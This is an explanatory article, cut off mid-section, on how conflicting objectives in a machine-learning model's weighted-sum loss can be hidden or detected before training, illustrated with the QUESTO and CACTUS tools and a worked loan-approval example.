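# Conflicts among the objectives given to a machine-learning system, and how to find them before training

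## Objective functions and what it means for their parts to conflict

Machine learning builds software from data. A programmer picks a general mathematical form with adjustable numbers, called parameters, instead of writing out rules. Training then changes those numbers step by step until the output is good enough, and the result is a model. A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories, such as spam and genuine mail. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes one that reads an email and returns 0.72, meaning a 72% chance that the message is spam. A person chooses the threshold above which messages are treated as spam, so this message goes to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5 but stays in the inbox if it is 0.8. The correct answer for a training item, here "spam" or "not spam", is its label.

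An objective function is the formula for the number that training raises or lowers. For a classifier, that number is usually a loss, which measures how far the model's predictions lie from the labels. One simple loss squares each error, so an error of 3 gives a loss of 9 and an error of 1 gives a loss of 1. In reinforcement learning, where a system takes a sequence of actions, as in driving a car, the number is a reward, which training raises. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) treats "objective function", "loss function" and "reward function" as rough equivalents that differ mainly in whether the designer wants a high value or a low one. Putting a minus sign in front of a reward turns it into a loss, so the arithmetic below uses losses, and lower is better.

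People seldom want only one thing from a model. The owner of a spam filter wants it to catch spam, wants genuine mail to get through, and may want the program to fit on a phone. The usual way to handle this is to write each goal as its own term, multiply each term by a number (its weight) and add them up:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ

The objective function is a weighted sum in which each term is one objective. Degrave and Korshunova (2021), in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, find such sums throughout machine learning, from penalties that keep a model's parameters small to game environments that add up the rewards for partial goals. The same formula can also be used to choose among models instead of training one. Das and Endert (2021), in *CACTUS*, use it to score a batch of candidate classifiers and keep the one with the highest score.

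Combining objectives into a weighted sum is practical because standard training software minimises a single number very well. But if two of the terms set requirements that no model could meet together, training still returns a model and a score, with no error message.

### Contradiction, trade-off, independence and support

A specification is everything a person states about what a model should do: the objectives, their weights, any hard limits (constraints), examples, and written rules. Two parts of a specification can be related in one of four ways.

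- **Contradiction.** No possible model meets both. Example: "label this photograph Dog" and "label this photograph Cat", for a classifier that gives each photograph one label.
- **Trade-off.** Among the models within reach, doing better on one means doing worse on the other. Example: raising a spam filter's threshold saves genuine mail and lets more spam in.
- **Independence.** Changing one leaves the other alone. Example: accurate rain forecasts and accurate spam sorting, when two separate models do the two jobs.
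- **Mutual support.** Improving one improves the other. Example: a route planner that shortens the drive usually saves fuel as well.

Contradictions and trade-offs are both specification conflicts, and in a weighted sum they look alike. Log loss, a common loss for classifiers, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the stated label. If the photograph with two labels has weight w on "Dog" and 1 − w on "Cat", its loss is −w ln p − (1 − w) ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives to "Dog". This is lowest at p = w. With equal weights, the best possible classifier therefore gives "Dog" a probability of 50%, and its loss on that photograph is about 0.69 however long it trains. Minimizing the sum produces a compromise between two demands that cannot both be met, and nobody would notice this in an average over ten thousand photographs.

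The two kinds of conflict differ in whether a better model would help. If two objectives require different labels for the same photograph, and it can have only one, no increase in model size will satisfy both. But a more capable spam filter can catch more spam and also lose less genuine mail, so a trade-off between those objectives holds only for a particular set of reachable models. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this for linear neural networks, a simplified kind of network, that learn several prediction tasks together. If the shared middle layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can reach the lowest possible training loss on every task at once. If the layer is narrower, the same objectives on the same data conflict.

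Purshouse and Fleming (2003) noted in *On the Evolutionary Optimisation of Many Conflicting Objectives* that conflict and harmony may both occur between the same two objectives. A single correlation can therefore miss a conflict. Lankaites Pinheiro, Landa-Silva and Atkin (2025), in *A Technique Based on Trade-off Maps to Visualise and Analyse Relationships*, use the Kendall coefficient, which is the number of pairs of solutions in which the two objectives move together, minus the number in which they move apart, divided by the total number of pairs. They read a value below −0.5 as strong conflict and a value above 0.5 as strong harmony. In one of their examples, two objectives oppose each other over half the range and support each other over the other half. The overall coefficient suggests that the two are independent, which is wrong nearly everywhere. In another example, with three objectives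 and 19 solutions, no solution scores above 50 on all three at once, yet none of the pairwise correlations is strong. A strongly negative correlation is good evidence of a trade-off, but one near zero is weak evidence either way.

### Trade-offs that nobody chose

Most design consists of making trade-offs between things a person really wants, and there is nothing wrong with that. The vocabulary for making these trade-offs well comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A model is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The loss values of all such models form the Pareto front. No algorithm can settle which point on the front to pick, because the choice is a matter of preference.

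Weights are one way to state the preference, because they fix an exchange rate between the objectives. Suppose a hospital trains a screening model on the loss 20 × (missed tumours) + 1 × (false alarms). Under this loss, avoiding one missed tumour is worth up to twenty extra false alarms. A doctor might defend that rate, or argue for fifty. The problem arises when somebody leaves both weights at the default of 1 and so treats a missed tumour as no worse than a false alarm, without realising they have set a rate at all.

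Some requirements should not be traded against other objectives at all, and a weighted sum is the wrong tool for these. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that it changes what such a requirement means. A constraint such as "no unsafe responses" states the required level, so relaxing it is visible. If the requirement is instead written as a penalty term, it has only a coefficient, and lowering that coefficient relaxes the requirement while looking like routine tuning. A language model may then produce a few unsafe responses in return for a modest gain in helpfulness. They do not extend the argument to soft preferences, which they accept penalties may suit better.

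### Three ways a weighted sum hides a conflict

**The total loss can improve while one term gets worse.** Suppose two equally weighted losses start at 0.60 and 0.30, for a total of 0.90, and end training at 0.20 and 0.45, for a total of 0.65. The total has fallen, but the second loss has risen by 50%. According to Degrave and Korshunova, people watch the total and hardly ever plot the separate losses against each other. This is the easiest of the three problems to fix, since recording each term separately takes almost no extra work. However, a rising term shows only that one objective got worse in that run, which a poor training procedure can cause even when the objectives don't conflict.

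**Different scales make the written weights misleading.** A delivery company might give lateness a weight of 0.7 and cost a weight of 0.3. An order that comes 5 minutes late and costs 12 euros then contributes 3.5 for lateness and 3.6 for cost, so the two count about equally despite the weights. If an engineer switches the lateness log from minutes to seconds, the contributions become 210 and 3.6, and cost barely affects the objective even though the weights haven't changed. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), written from a delivery company that faces such problems, lists scales and units among the reasons people find weights hard to interpret even when they are willing to supply them.

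*Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) describes the standard remedy, which is to normalise the terms by rescaling each to a common range before weighting it. This helps, but it requires knowing the range of values each objective takes. The natural range runs from the best value an objective can reach to its worst value among the Pareto-optimal solutions. That worst value depends on the Pareto front, which the designer does not yet know, so in practice people estimate it.

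A common scale does not make the effect of the weights predictable either. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave averages near 50%, with a maximum of 54%, and the six largest gave 75% or more. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search between two neighbouring coefficients might well have produced 70%, so the result shows only how abruptly the outcome can change with the weight. In a second case, they wanted to remove half of a network's parameters, and finding an acceptable coefficient took seven complete training runs.

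**Some Pareto-optimal models are out of reach of every weighting.** This one surprises people, and it is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that only three models are available, with these losses:

| Model | First loss | Second loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Model B is Pareto-optimal. A is worse than B on the second loss and C is worse on the first, so neither of them matches B on both. B is also the only balanced choice, and many people would pick it. Now put weight w on the first loss and 1 − w on the second:

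| w | A scores | B scores | C scores | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.18 | C |
| 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.46 | C |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | A and C |
| 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.54 | A |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.82 | A |

B scores highest only when w is between 0.4375 and 0.5625. A scores 0.9 − 0.8w, C scores 0.1 + 0.8w, and B scores 0.55 whatever w is, so B beats A when w is above 0.4375 and beats C when w is below 0.5625.

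When the models are plotted with one loss on each axis, minimising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight ruler in from the corner where both losses are zero, at a tilt set by the weights, until it touches a model. If the front bulges towards that corner, the ruler can touch every point on it at some tilt. If the front bends away, as it does here with B behind the straight line from A to C, the ruler touches an end first. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives the two theorems that make this exact. The first is that any model that minimises a weighted sum with all weights positive is Pareto-optimal. The second is the converse, that some weighting finds each Pareto-optimal model, which is guaranteed when the front is convex but can fail otherwise.

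The gap also appears when the choice of models is continuous. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, a single number x, between 0 and 90 degrees, sets both losses. The first is cos x and the second is sin x. If the second must not exceed 0.5, the best permitted choice is x = 30°, where the first loss is about 0.87. Minimising cos x + c sin x never finds it. When c is below 1, the minimum is at 90°, where the second loss is 1, twice the limit. Raising c above 1 moves the minimum to 0°, where the second loss is zero and the first is at its maximum of 1. Someone tuning c would see the result jump between these extremes around c = 1 and would probably conclude that it was sensitive to the coefficient.

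Hu and colleagues looked for the same effect in real data. They trained a very narrow linear network 100,000 times to predict the forces in three joints of a robot arm, drawing the task weights at random each time. The results clustered at the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, where one or two of the three tasks do well. None fell in a large middle region where all three do reasonably well, though two other training methods, which do not fix the weights in advance, reached it. This is solid evidence for the kind of network they used, but it is much less clear how often large modern networks have this gap. The same paper cites several experiments in which well-tuned weighted sums matched or beat the specialised methods. Checking a given model for the gap is also hard, because tracing the front takes more work than the original training.

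One way around the gap is to replace a weight with a limit. Minimising the second loss while keeping the first no higher than 0.6 rules out C and selects B over A. Another way, from Hu and colleagues, is to randomise. Choosing between A and C with a fair coin flip for each input gives average losses of 0.5 and 0.5, which are better than B's on both counts. If randomising is allowed, B is not Pareto-optimal. It is debatable whether it should be allowed, because each input still gets either A's lopsided treatment or C's, and only the average is balanced.

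### When a conflict becomes visible

Some of these conflicts are clear before any training, while others appear only at the end. Das and Endert divide them into "before-model" and "after-model" conflicts. Dividing each group in two gives a more useful picture of what a designer can know and when.

The specification alone exposes many contradictions. If a user lists forty photographs as belonging together under "Dog" and lists five of them as model examples of "Cat", a program can find the overlap by comparing the lists, without opening a photograph (Das and Endert catalogue similar conflicts for classifiers). Such a finding is certain, and any of the five photographs serves as a witness, a concrete item that shows why the two requirements cannot both hold. Most trade-offs cannot be detected at this stage because they depend on which models training can produce, and a formula does not contain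 that information.

The data can reveal contradictions that no reading of the objective function would, such as identical items with different labels. In simple settings, it can also show whether a weighted sum will be adequate. For the narrowest linear networks, Hu and colleagues give a test that needs no trained multi-task model. It uses the best linear predictions for each task, computed separately with a standard formula. If reversing the signs of some of these predictions can leave no pair negatively correlated, weighted sums reach the whole front; otherwise, they miss part of it. With three tasks, no such reversal exists when exactly one or all three of the correlations are negative, as happened with the robot-arm data. Nobody has a comparable test for deep networks. Outputs from earlier, similar problems are another source of information at this stage. Lankaites Pinheiro and colleagues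 recommend their correlation analysis, which needs a set of good solutions to start from, because real-world instances of a problem often resemble one another and earlier solutions can therefore be used.

A pilot run, a short or small training run done to learn something before the full one, is the first chance to observe how objectives interact in the kind of model being built. *LLM-Based Evaluation Planning for Heterogeneous Optimization* (Ran, Brulin and colleagues, 2026) describes small experiments and partial runs as useful but imperfect information. For example, some methods adjust a penalty's weight during training, raising it for as long as the model breaks the constraint. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a weight that never stops growing often means that no model can satisfy the constraint. In a short run, though, the weight may still be climbing only because it has not had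 time to settle, as happened with the slowest settings in their own experiment. A small pilot model can also show a trade-off that the full model would have had the capacity to avoid, so a conflict in a pilot is a reason to investigate further but does not prove that the full model will have the same conflict.

The remaining conflicts show up only in the finished model. A constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data, and the balance that the weights in the objective function actually produce can't be measured until the model exists. Rudner and Toner distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer wrote down) and the revealed specification (what the system does in use). They worry mainly about gaps that develop slowly and at scale. They describe social media platforms that trained recommendation systems to maximise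 engagement, when their owners presumably also wanted to avoid radicalising anyone. Those two goals appear to conflict for some users, but only the first was in the objective function, so comparing its terms with one another would not have revealed the conflict.

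## Kinds of conflict in specifying a classifier

A loan officer may know that some clients matter more than others and that a few records are junk, but turning that knowledge into an objective function requires writing code. *QUESTO* (Das, Xu et al., 2020) describes a program that writes the function for such people. The user clicks on rows and columns in a data table and drags sliders, and the program turns these actions into terms of a weighted sum. Since the terms come from a short, fixed list, one can check which of them can contradict each other.

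QUESTO mainly uses the finished formula to choose among models. It passes the formula to Hyperopt, a tool that tries training settings automatically (known as Auto-ML). Hyperopt trains 100 classifiers with different settings, scores each with the user's formula and ranks them. In the researchers' setup, the classifiers were random forests, collections of decision trees that vote on the answer. The user picks a classifier, looks at its mistakes, changes some requests and starts another round.

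### Fifteen requests in four categories

To decide what users should be able to ask for, Das and colleagues reviewed 61 papers on interactive machine learning and visual analytics (software for analysing data through interactive graphics). They grouped papers with similar interactions, revised the groups until satisfied, and arrived at 15 types of "constraint" in four categories. The paper doesn't list all 15 together, but the types it names total 15 if its four performance metrics are counted separately for training and test data. QUESTO treats most of these constraints as preferences rather than hard limits. It scores them from 0 to 1 and adds up the weighted scores, so the search can give up part of one to gain on another.

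The first category, instance-based requests, concerns particular rows of the data:

- **Similarity.** The listed items should all get the same label, but the user does not specify which. The user can also name pairs that should get different labels.
- **Candidate.** The listed items are good examples of a class that the user names. QUESTO gives them extra weight in training and scores the share that the model puts in that class.
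- **Critical.** The model should get these items right, even if it does worse on others. A lender might list its most profitable clients. The score is the share of the listed items that the model labels correctly.
- **Ignore.** The listed items are noise, or the user does not care how the model labels them. QUESTO drops them from the training data and from metrics such as precision.

Feature-based requests concern the table's columns, such as income or age, which machine-learning researchers call features. Feature selection limits the classifier to the columns the user picks. Users can also state from their own knowledge that some columns are correlated or that a column barely varies, and QUESTO then discards columns on that basis.

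The other two categories, Train-objectives and Test-objectives, contain the standard metrics. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Precision is the share of the items placed in a class that belong there, recall is the share of a class's items that the model finds, and the F1 score combines the two. Train-objectives apply these metrics to the data the model learned from, and Test-objectives apply them to data held back from training. A model that does well on the training data but badly on the held-back data has overfitted, meaning it has learned peculiarities of its examples that do not carry over to new cases.

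Suppose a bank uses these requests to specify a classifier that approves or declines loans. The bank's lists contain eight past applicants, and the classifier may use only income and debt.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Correct label | Listed under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62,000 | 5,000 | approve | Similarity, Candidate (approve) |
| 2 | 58,000 | 8,000 | approve | Similarity, Candidate (approve) |
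| 3 | 55,000 | 9,000 | approve | Similarity, Critical |
| 4 | 54,000 | 31,000 | decline | Similarity, Candidate (decline), Critical |
| 5 | 33,000 | 4,000 | approve | Critical, Ignore |
| 6 | 21,000 | 26,000 | decline | Ignore |
| 7 | 40,000 | 15,000 | approve | Critical |
| 8 | 40,000 | 15,000 | decline | Critical |

None of these requests looks foolish on its own. A person could easily build up lists like these over several sessions, especially if the program never compares them.

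### How people used QUESTO

Das and colleagues tested QUESTO with 16 students aged 21 to 29 who could write basic Python. Each student worked both with QUESTO and by writing code, in random order. The data covered 5,000 San Francisco city employees, and the classifier had to predict which of five departments each person worked in. The first task was to specify Similarity within three minutes, and the second was to specify Critical and Candidate within five. The third combined seven requests, including accuracy and precision, and had a seven-minute limit. The researchers also compared the resulting models with those an Auto-ML tool produced without the users' requests.

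Participants found QUESTO easier to use than coding, rating it 4.53 out of 5 against 3.22. They rated their mental workload at 4.30 out of 10 with QUESTO and 8.87 when coding. All of them finished every task with QUESTO, but three ran out of time on the third task when coding. Auto-ML alone produced more accurate models on the first and third tasks, but QUESTO's models better met the users' requests.

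The evidence for that last finding is weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers report p < 0.03 for all three tasks, but the test statistic they give for the second task (2.25, with one degree of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.13. If there were no ties, that statistic means QUESTO's model came out ahead for 11 of the 16 participants, compared with 13 on the first task and 14 on the third. The measure used to compare the models also favoured QUESTO. It was a weighted average of the same scores that QUESTO had searched for and Auto-ML had not, so a win on it mostly confirms that QUESTO's search worked.

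The researchers also noticed that participants sometimes contradicted themselves by listing items as Candidate and, in a later round, putting some of the same items under Ignore. QUESTO could not warn them when this happened. The paper doesn't give a count, so it's unclear how common these contradictions are. One participant found it hard to improve a classifier once there were more than four requests to satisfy, possibly because of contradictions, trade-offs or the difficulty of the task.

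### Finding the contradictions by hand

The bank's first contradiction involves applicants 1 and 4. Under Similarity they must get the same label, but the Candidate lists give applicant 1 as an example of "approve" and applicant 4 as an example of "decline". No classifier can satisfy both requirements, so the pair is a witness to the contradiction. Applicants 2 and 4 are also a witness.

The bank can resolve both conflicts by removing applicant 4 from the Similarity group. The more obvious repair, deleting applicant 4 from the "decline" examples, would leave applicants 3 and 4 in conflict. Both are Critical, so the classifier must approve one and decline the other, but Similarity requires their labels to match. Finding this conflict is slightly harder because the bank must check the applicants' recorded labels as well as the lists.

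Applicants 7 and 8 are a different case because each appears on only one list. They have the same income and debt, the only features the classifier may use, so it gives both the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) states the general rule that, within any set of items with identical features, a decision tree makes at least as many errors as there are items with the less common label. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) had already proved the same for ordered lists of if-then rules, and the reasoning holds for any classifier that computes a label from the features. Because this minimum is known in advance, both papers use it to speed up their search for the best model.

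The bank's classifier can therefore get at most four of the five Critical applicants right, which caps that score at 0.8. Randomising does not raise the average score above this cap either. If the classifier approves people with these figures with probability p, it is right about applicant 7 with probability p and about applicant 8 with probability 1 − p, so on average it gets one of the two right. The contradiction disappears if the bank allows another column, such as years in the current job, and the two applicants differ on it.

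The bank marked applicant 5 as both Critical and Ignore. If Ignore means only that the bank does not mind how applicant 5 is classified, a classifier that labels the applicant correctly satisfies both requests, and it might do so even if trained without that row. The contradiction is in the instructions for building the objective function, which cannot both count applicant 5 and leave applicant 5 out. QUESTO's published scoring rules don't state which request takes priority. If the bank chose Ignore because it suspects the record is wrong, the conflict is more serious, because Critical then rewards the classifier for reproducing a label that the bank does not trust.

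QUESTO would return a ranked list of models despite all of this. To score Similarity, it finds the most common correct label in the group, here "approve", and counts how many members the model gives that label. Suppose a classifier approves applicants 1, 2 and 3, gets applicant 5 right (and the program counts it), and gets one of applicants 7 and 8 right. Only the decision on applicant 4 remains:

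| Decision on applicant 4 | Similarity | Candidate | Critical | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Approve | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

With equal weights, the search selects a classifier that declines applicant 4. If the user raises the weight on Similarity above about 52% and splits the rest equally, it selects one that approves the loan. In both cases, the user isn't told that the requests can't all be satisfied together. The scoring rule also departs from the definition of Similarity. A classifier that declined all four members of the group would give them the same label, as the user asked, but would score zero.

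### The classification of Das and Endert

Das and Endert studied these unnoticed contradictions in 2021, keeping QUESTO's four categories. They first separate logic-based conflicts from breaches of good machine-learning practice. In their example of a logic-based conflict, the user groups items under Similarity and also lists some of them under Candidate. Their examples of bad practice are choosing a classifier by Train-objectives alone, which risks overfitting, and measuring only accuracy on unbalanced data, where one class is much rarer than the rest.

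Their division into before-model and after-model conflicts applies only to the logic-based ones. Marking items as Critical and later putting some of them under Ignore creates a before-model conflict, which a program can detect from the requests. An after-model conflict may take many rounds of model building to appear. For example, a heavy weight on training accuracy may keep the search from finding any model that also satisfies Similarity. A program could infer such a conflict from its logs by looking for objectives that repeatedly go unmet or that never succeed together.

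Das and Endert's tool, CACTUS, handles only logic-based conflicts that a program can find before training. They do not address after-model conflicts or breaches of good practice.

### Where the categories overlap

Dividing conflicts by when they appear helps a designer decide when to look for them, but the timing depends on the check as much as on the conflict. A program that only compares lists of applicants would find nothing wrong with applicants 7 and 8. After a dozen rounds, the Critical score in its logs would never have risen above 0.8, which would look like an after-model conflict. Sorting the table by income and debt would have revealed the same contradiction before any training. The user needs to know whether a better model would remove the conflict, and cannot tell this from its late appearance.

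The example of training accuracy against Similarity also fits badly under "logic-based", since it is at most a trade-off. Wanting both is not a logical error, and a more flexible model might well achieve both. The search tries only 100 random forests, so it might have missed a suitable one. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) distinguishes contradictions from trade-offs without reference to time. The distinction depends on whether any model in the whole space of possible models could pass every test, trivial cases aside. Its main example is a set of fairness measures.

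*ConflictGuide* (2026) has a much larger taxonomy, with nine top-level causes and 110 mechanisms, and also distinguishes conflicts that ease from those that persist. It gives unstable or inconsistent labelling its own category, on the grounds that changes to the model alone cannot remove the conflict. The conflict between applicants 7 and 8 would belong in this category if a clerk had recorded one of their outcomes wrongly. If both labels are right, the bank should reconsider using only two columns. An alert that didn't identify the cause of the conflict would not help the bank choose between these repairs.

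Das and Endert are too strict in describing the overlap between Similarity and Candidate as logically incorrect, because applicants 1 and 2 are on both lists and cause no conflict by themselves. Without applicant 4, the requests would support each other. The group must share a label and two of its members are examples of "approve", so applicant 3 should be approved too, which is correct. Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with what a system must do, uses the term "boundary conditions" for the particular circumstances under which otherwise compatible goals conflict (Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues, 2016, *Goal-conflict detection based on temporal satisfiability checking*). For Similarity and Candidate, the boundary condition is that one group contains examples of two different classes. Checking for it requires the class names as well as the lists, but avoids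 false alarms when the examples agree.

Comparing requests two at a time can also miss contradictions. Suppose the bank asks for different labels for applicants 1 and 6, for 6 and 7, and for 1 and 7. Any two of these requests can be met together, but not all three, because there are only two labels for three people. Davidson and Ravi (2007), in *Intractability and Clustering with Constraints*, show that the same problem in clustering, where a program sorts items into groups without given labels, is equivalent to colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. A program can check this quickly for two labels by following the connections, but for three or more the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every input. QUESTO's test data have five departments, so they fall into this harder category. Finding the smallest number of requests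 to delete so that the rest can all be met is hard even to approximate. These are worst-case results, though, and the few dozen requests that a person enters by hand should seldom cause difficulty.

Some contradictions do not involve particular applicants, so comparing lists of rows would not reveal them. If the bank selects income and debt as the only permitted columns and also marks them as strongly correlated, QUESTO receives instructions both to use and to discard them.

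Requests can also interfere with each other without being contradictory. *When is Constrained Clustering Beneficial, and Why?* (Wagstaff, Basu and Davidson, 2006) measures this for requests that two items be in the same group or in different groups. Inconsistency is the share of requests that an algorithm breaks when it runs without them. Incoherence is conflict among the requests themselves, for instance when two items that must share a group lie farther apart than two items that must not. All the requests came from the true labels, so they could always be satisfied together. Accuracy still fell as inconsistency rose (a correlation of −0.80) and as incoherence rose (−0.82 and −0.74 on two measures). These figures pool four data sets, so they may partly reflect differences in difficulty between the data sets. Incoherence can be computed from the requests and the data alone, but measuring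 inconsistency requires running the algorithm first, which is closer to a pilot run.

### Whether bad practice is a conflict

Suppose 950 of the bank's 1,000 past applicants deserved approval. A classifier that approves everyone is 95% accurate and never stops a bad loan. If accuracy is the only objective, that classifier does very well by the specification. The specification has no conflict, since it contains only one objective, but it leaves out something the bank wanted.

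*IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark of defects in written research ideas, makes this distinction in its labelling rules, which reserve "inconsistency" for explicit claims that conflict and treat a missing detail as incompleteness. By that standard, neither of Das and Endert's examples of bad practice is a conflict. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses a formula from requirements engineering, D, S ⊨ R, to explain how a specification can fail without contradicting itself. The formula means that the specification S, together with assumptions D about the world, should guarantee the requirements R. Scoring accuracy alone can be reasonable if approvals and refusals are about equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally serious. Here the assumption about how common they are is false, so the same specification does not deliver what the bank needs.

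The wider use of "conflict" still has some merit, because good practice partly reflects goals that people hold but don't write down, such as wanting a model to work on new data, and those goals can conflict with the written ones. Suppose the bank now adds recall on bad loans as an objective. A classifier that catches 40 of the 50 bad loans but turns away 60 good applicants makes 70 mistakes, so its accuracy is 93%, two percentage points lower than if the bank approved everyone. If these are the best models available, the bank has to trade accuracy against recall.

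Even so, it is better to separate omissions from conflicts, because a user fixes an omission by adding a requirement and a conflict by giving one up. Removing conflicts also does little for requirements that nobody stated. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested this on prompts, the written instructions given to language models. In about 11.4% of pairs of requirements, stating one lowered the model's accuracy on the other by more than 5%. After the researchers removed the conflicting requirements, the variation between prompts was 0.8% for requirements that the prompts stated and 7.1% for those they left out. Language models are very different from loan classifiers, so the numbers will not carry over, but unstated requirements were clearly a problem even without conflicts.

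Both of Das and Endert's examples of bad practice are also easy to detect before training. A program can count the labels to check whether the classes are unbalanced, and it can search the objective function for terms that use test data.

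## CACTUS: showing a user the conflicts before training

Eight loan applicants are few enough to check by hand, but a data table in practical use may have thousands of rows. CACTUS, a prototype that Das and Endert presented at the IEEE VIS conference in October 2021, compares the lists automatically and displays the overlaps. The user can then fix the objective function before spending time on training.

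### How CACTUS finds and displays conflicts

The user writes an objective function in a Jupyter notebook (a document that mixes Python code with its output) or builds one in a visual interface such as QUESTO. CACTUS reads it as a weighted sum:

O = s₁ω₁ + s₂ω₂ + … + sₖωₖ

Each ω is an objective and each s is its weight. The model search looks for a high value of O. For finding conflicts, each objective is a set of row IDs from the training data. Candidate can hold a separate set for each class.

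A component called the conflict parser goes through every pair of objectives and finds the rows that appear in both sets. Four objectives make six pairs, and ten make 45. If two sets share any rows, the parser stores the names of the two objectives with the IDs of the shared rows, and CACTUS reports a conflict. This is the whole detection method, and the parser never reads the values in a row.

The main screen shows the results as a table, with a column for each objective and a line for each pair of objectives that share rows. CACTUS draws small charts of the four data columns that vary most where a pair's line crosses the columns of its two objectives. In each chart, an outline shows how the whole training set is distributed over the data column's values, and a box plot on top shows where the objective's own rows lie. A bar chart next to these compares how much the shared rows vary with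 how much the two objectives' rows vary.

Clicking on a conflict opens a Venn diagram. The size of each circle reflects the number of rows in an objective, and the overlap contains the shared rows. When the user hovers over the overlap, CACTUS highlights those rows on scatterplots of the data.

The charts help the user decide which of the two lists the shared rows belong on, a decision the parser cannot make. If the shared rows look like the rest of the Ignore list, the user may decide that they are noise too. But this resemblance is weak evidence about what the user wants, because a client may resemble the noisy records in every column and still be the bank's most profitable one.

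### Resolving a conflict and retraining

The user can resolve a conflict through a menu by moving the shared rows to the objective on the left or right, removing them from the objective function, or exporting them to the notebook and rewriting the objectives there. Once the overlap is gone, its line disappears from the table. The user can also keep the overlap and change the objectives' weights with sliders. Setting a weight to zero switches that objective off.

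CACTUS recommends weights to users who are unsure which to choose. The first recommendations are random. As the user trains more models, CACTUS estimates which weights are likely to give high overall accuracy and a high score on the objective in question, and recommends those. This helps with the search, but past accuracy scores don't indicate how much of one objective the user would give up for another.

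CACTUS retrains with an Auto-ML search like QUESTO's, using either Hyperopt or the similar program Optuna. It then adds a bar above each objective's column to show how well the new model did on that objective, next to the bars from earlier rounds. It also saves every version of the objective function in a gallery, along with the model's validation accuracy (its accuracy on data held back for comparing models), and the user can return to any earlier version.

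The separate bars may be as useful as the conflict table. They show when one objective gets worse while the total improves, and over several rounds a user might notice that two objectives never do well together. CACTUS doesn't look for such trade-offs itself, so the user has to find them.

Das and Endert illustrate the process with an imaginary analyst called James, who wants to predict whether the cancer death rate in each US county is negligible, low, medium, high or very high. His first model has a validation accuracy of 65%, and an objective function with several requests raises it to 69%. CACTUS then shows him 39 counties that are on both the Similarity and Candidate lists, so he rewrites those lists. Next he looks at an overlap between Candidate and Ignore and discovers that 74 of his examples of "medium" counties really belong to other classes. He sets the weight on Candidate to zero,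 and accuracy reaches 80.1%. After he makes more changes, including one to an overlap between Critical and Ignore, it reaches 94.58%.

No participant in the user study produced the last figure. It also can't be credited to conflict detection alone, because James keeps adding and rewriting examples. His repair of the overlap between Critical and Ignore is questionable too. He replaces the disputed counties on the Critical list with others that have very similar data. The two lists no longer share any IDs, so the parser no longer reports a conflict. But if the original counties were on the Ignore list because their data were unreliable, James has now asked the model to get near-copies of them right.

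### Running the parser on the loan applicants

Das and Endert did not apply CACTUS to the bank's eight applicants, but their rule is simple enough to follow by hand. The bank has four lists of people: Similarity contains applicants 1 to 4, Candidate contains 1, 2 and 4, Critical contains 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8, and Ignore contains 5 and 6. Four of the six pairs overlap:

| Pair of objectives | Shared applicants | Is there a real conflict? |
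|---|---|---|
| Similarity, Candidate | 1, 2, 4 | Yes: 4 is an example of "decline", and 1 and 2 are examples of "approve" |
| Similarity, Critical | 3, 4 | Yes: their correct labels differ |
| Candidate, Critical | 4 | No: both ask for "decline" |
| Critical, Ignore | 5 | Yes: one counts the applicant and the other leaves the applicant out |

Three of these overlaps are real conflicts and one is a false alarm. Suppose the bank now makes the correct repair and takes applicant 4 out of the Similarity group. This fixes two of the conflicts, but the parser's table still lists four overlaps: applicants 1 and 2 in the first pair, 3 in the second, 4 in the third and 5 in the fourth. Only the last is a real conflict. The overlap between Similarity and Critical is now harmless, since approving applicants 1, 2 and 3 satisfies both requests.

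False alarms like these can do damage if the user trusts them. The bank would have to take applicant 3 off one of the lists to clear the warning for Similarity and Critical, giving up a request that caused no conflict.

The menu doesn't directly offer the correct repair either, because its commands apply to all the shared rows together. Moving applicants 1, 2 and 4 from Similarity to Candidate would leave applicant 3 alone in the Similarity group, where the request for matching labels means nothing. Moving them from Candidate to Similarity would empty the Candidate lists, and applicants 3 and 4 would still contradict each other. To move only applicant 4, the bank must export the rows and edit the lists in the notebook.

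Applicants 7 and 8 don't appear in the table. Both are only on the Critical list, so no two lists share them. Their contradiction comes from the permitted features, and the parser doesn't read feature values. So a designer could see an empty conflict table and still have a specification that no classifier can meet.

### Testing all the requests together

An overlap is only an indirect sign of a contradiction. The direct test is to ask whether any set of labels would satisfy every request at once. Let y₁ be the label that the classifier gives to applicant 1, and so on. The bank's original requests then become these conditions:

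- **Similarity:** y₁ = y₂ = y₃ = y₄
- **Candidate:** y₁ = y₂ = approve, and y₄ = decline
- **Critical:** y₃ = y₅ = y₇ = approve, and y₄ = y₈ = decline
- **Permitted features:** y₇ = y₈, because the classifier cannot tell these two applicants apart

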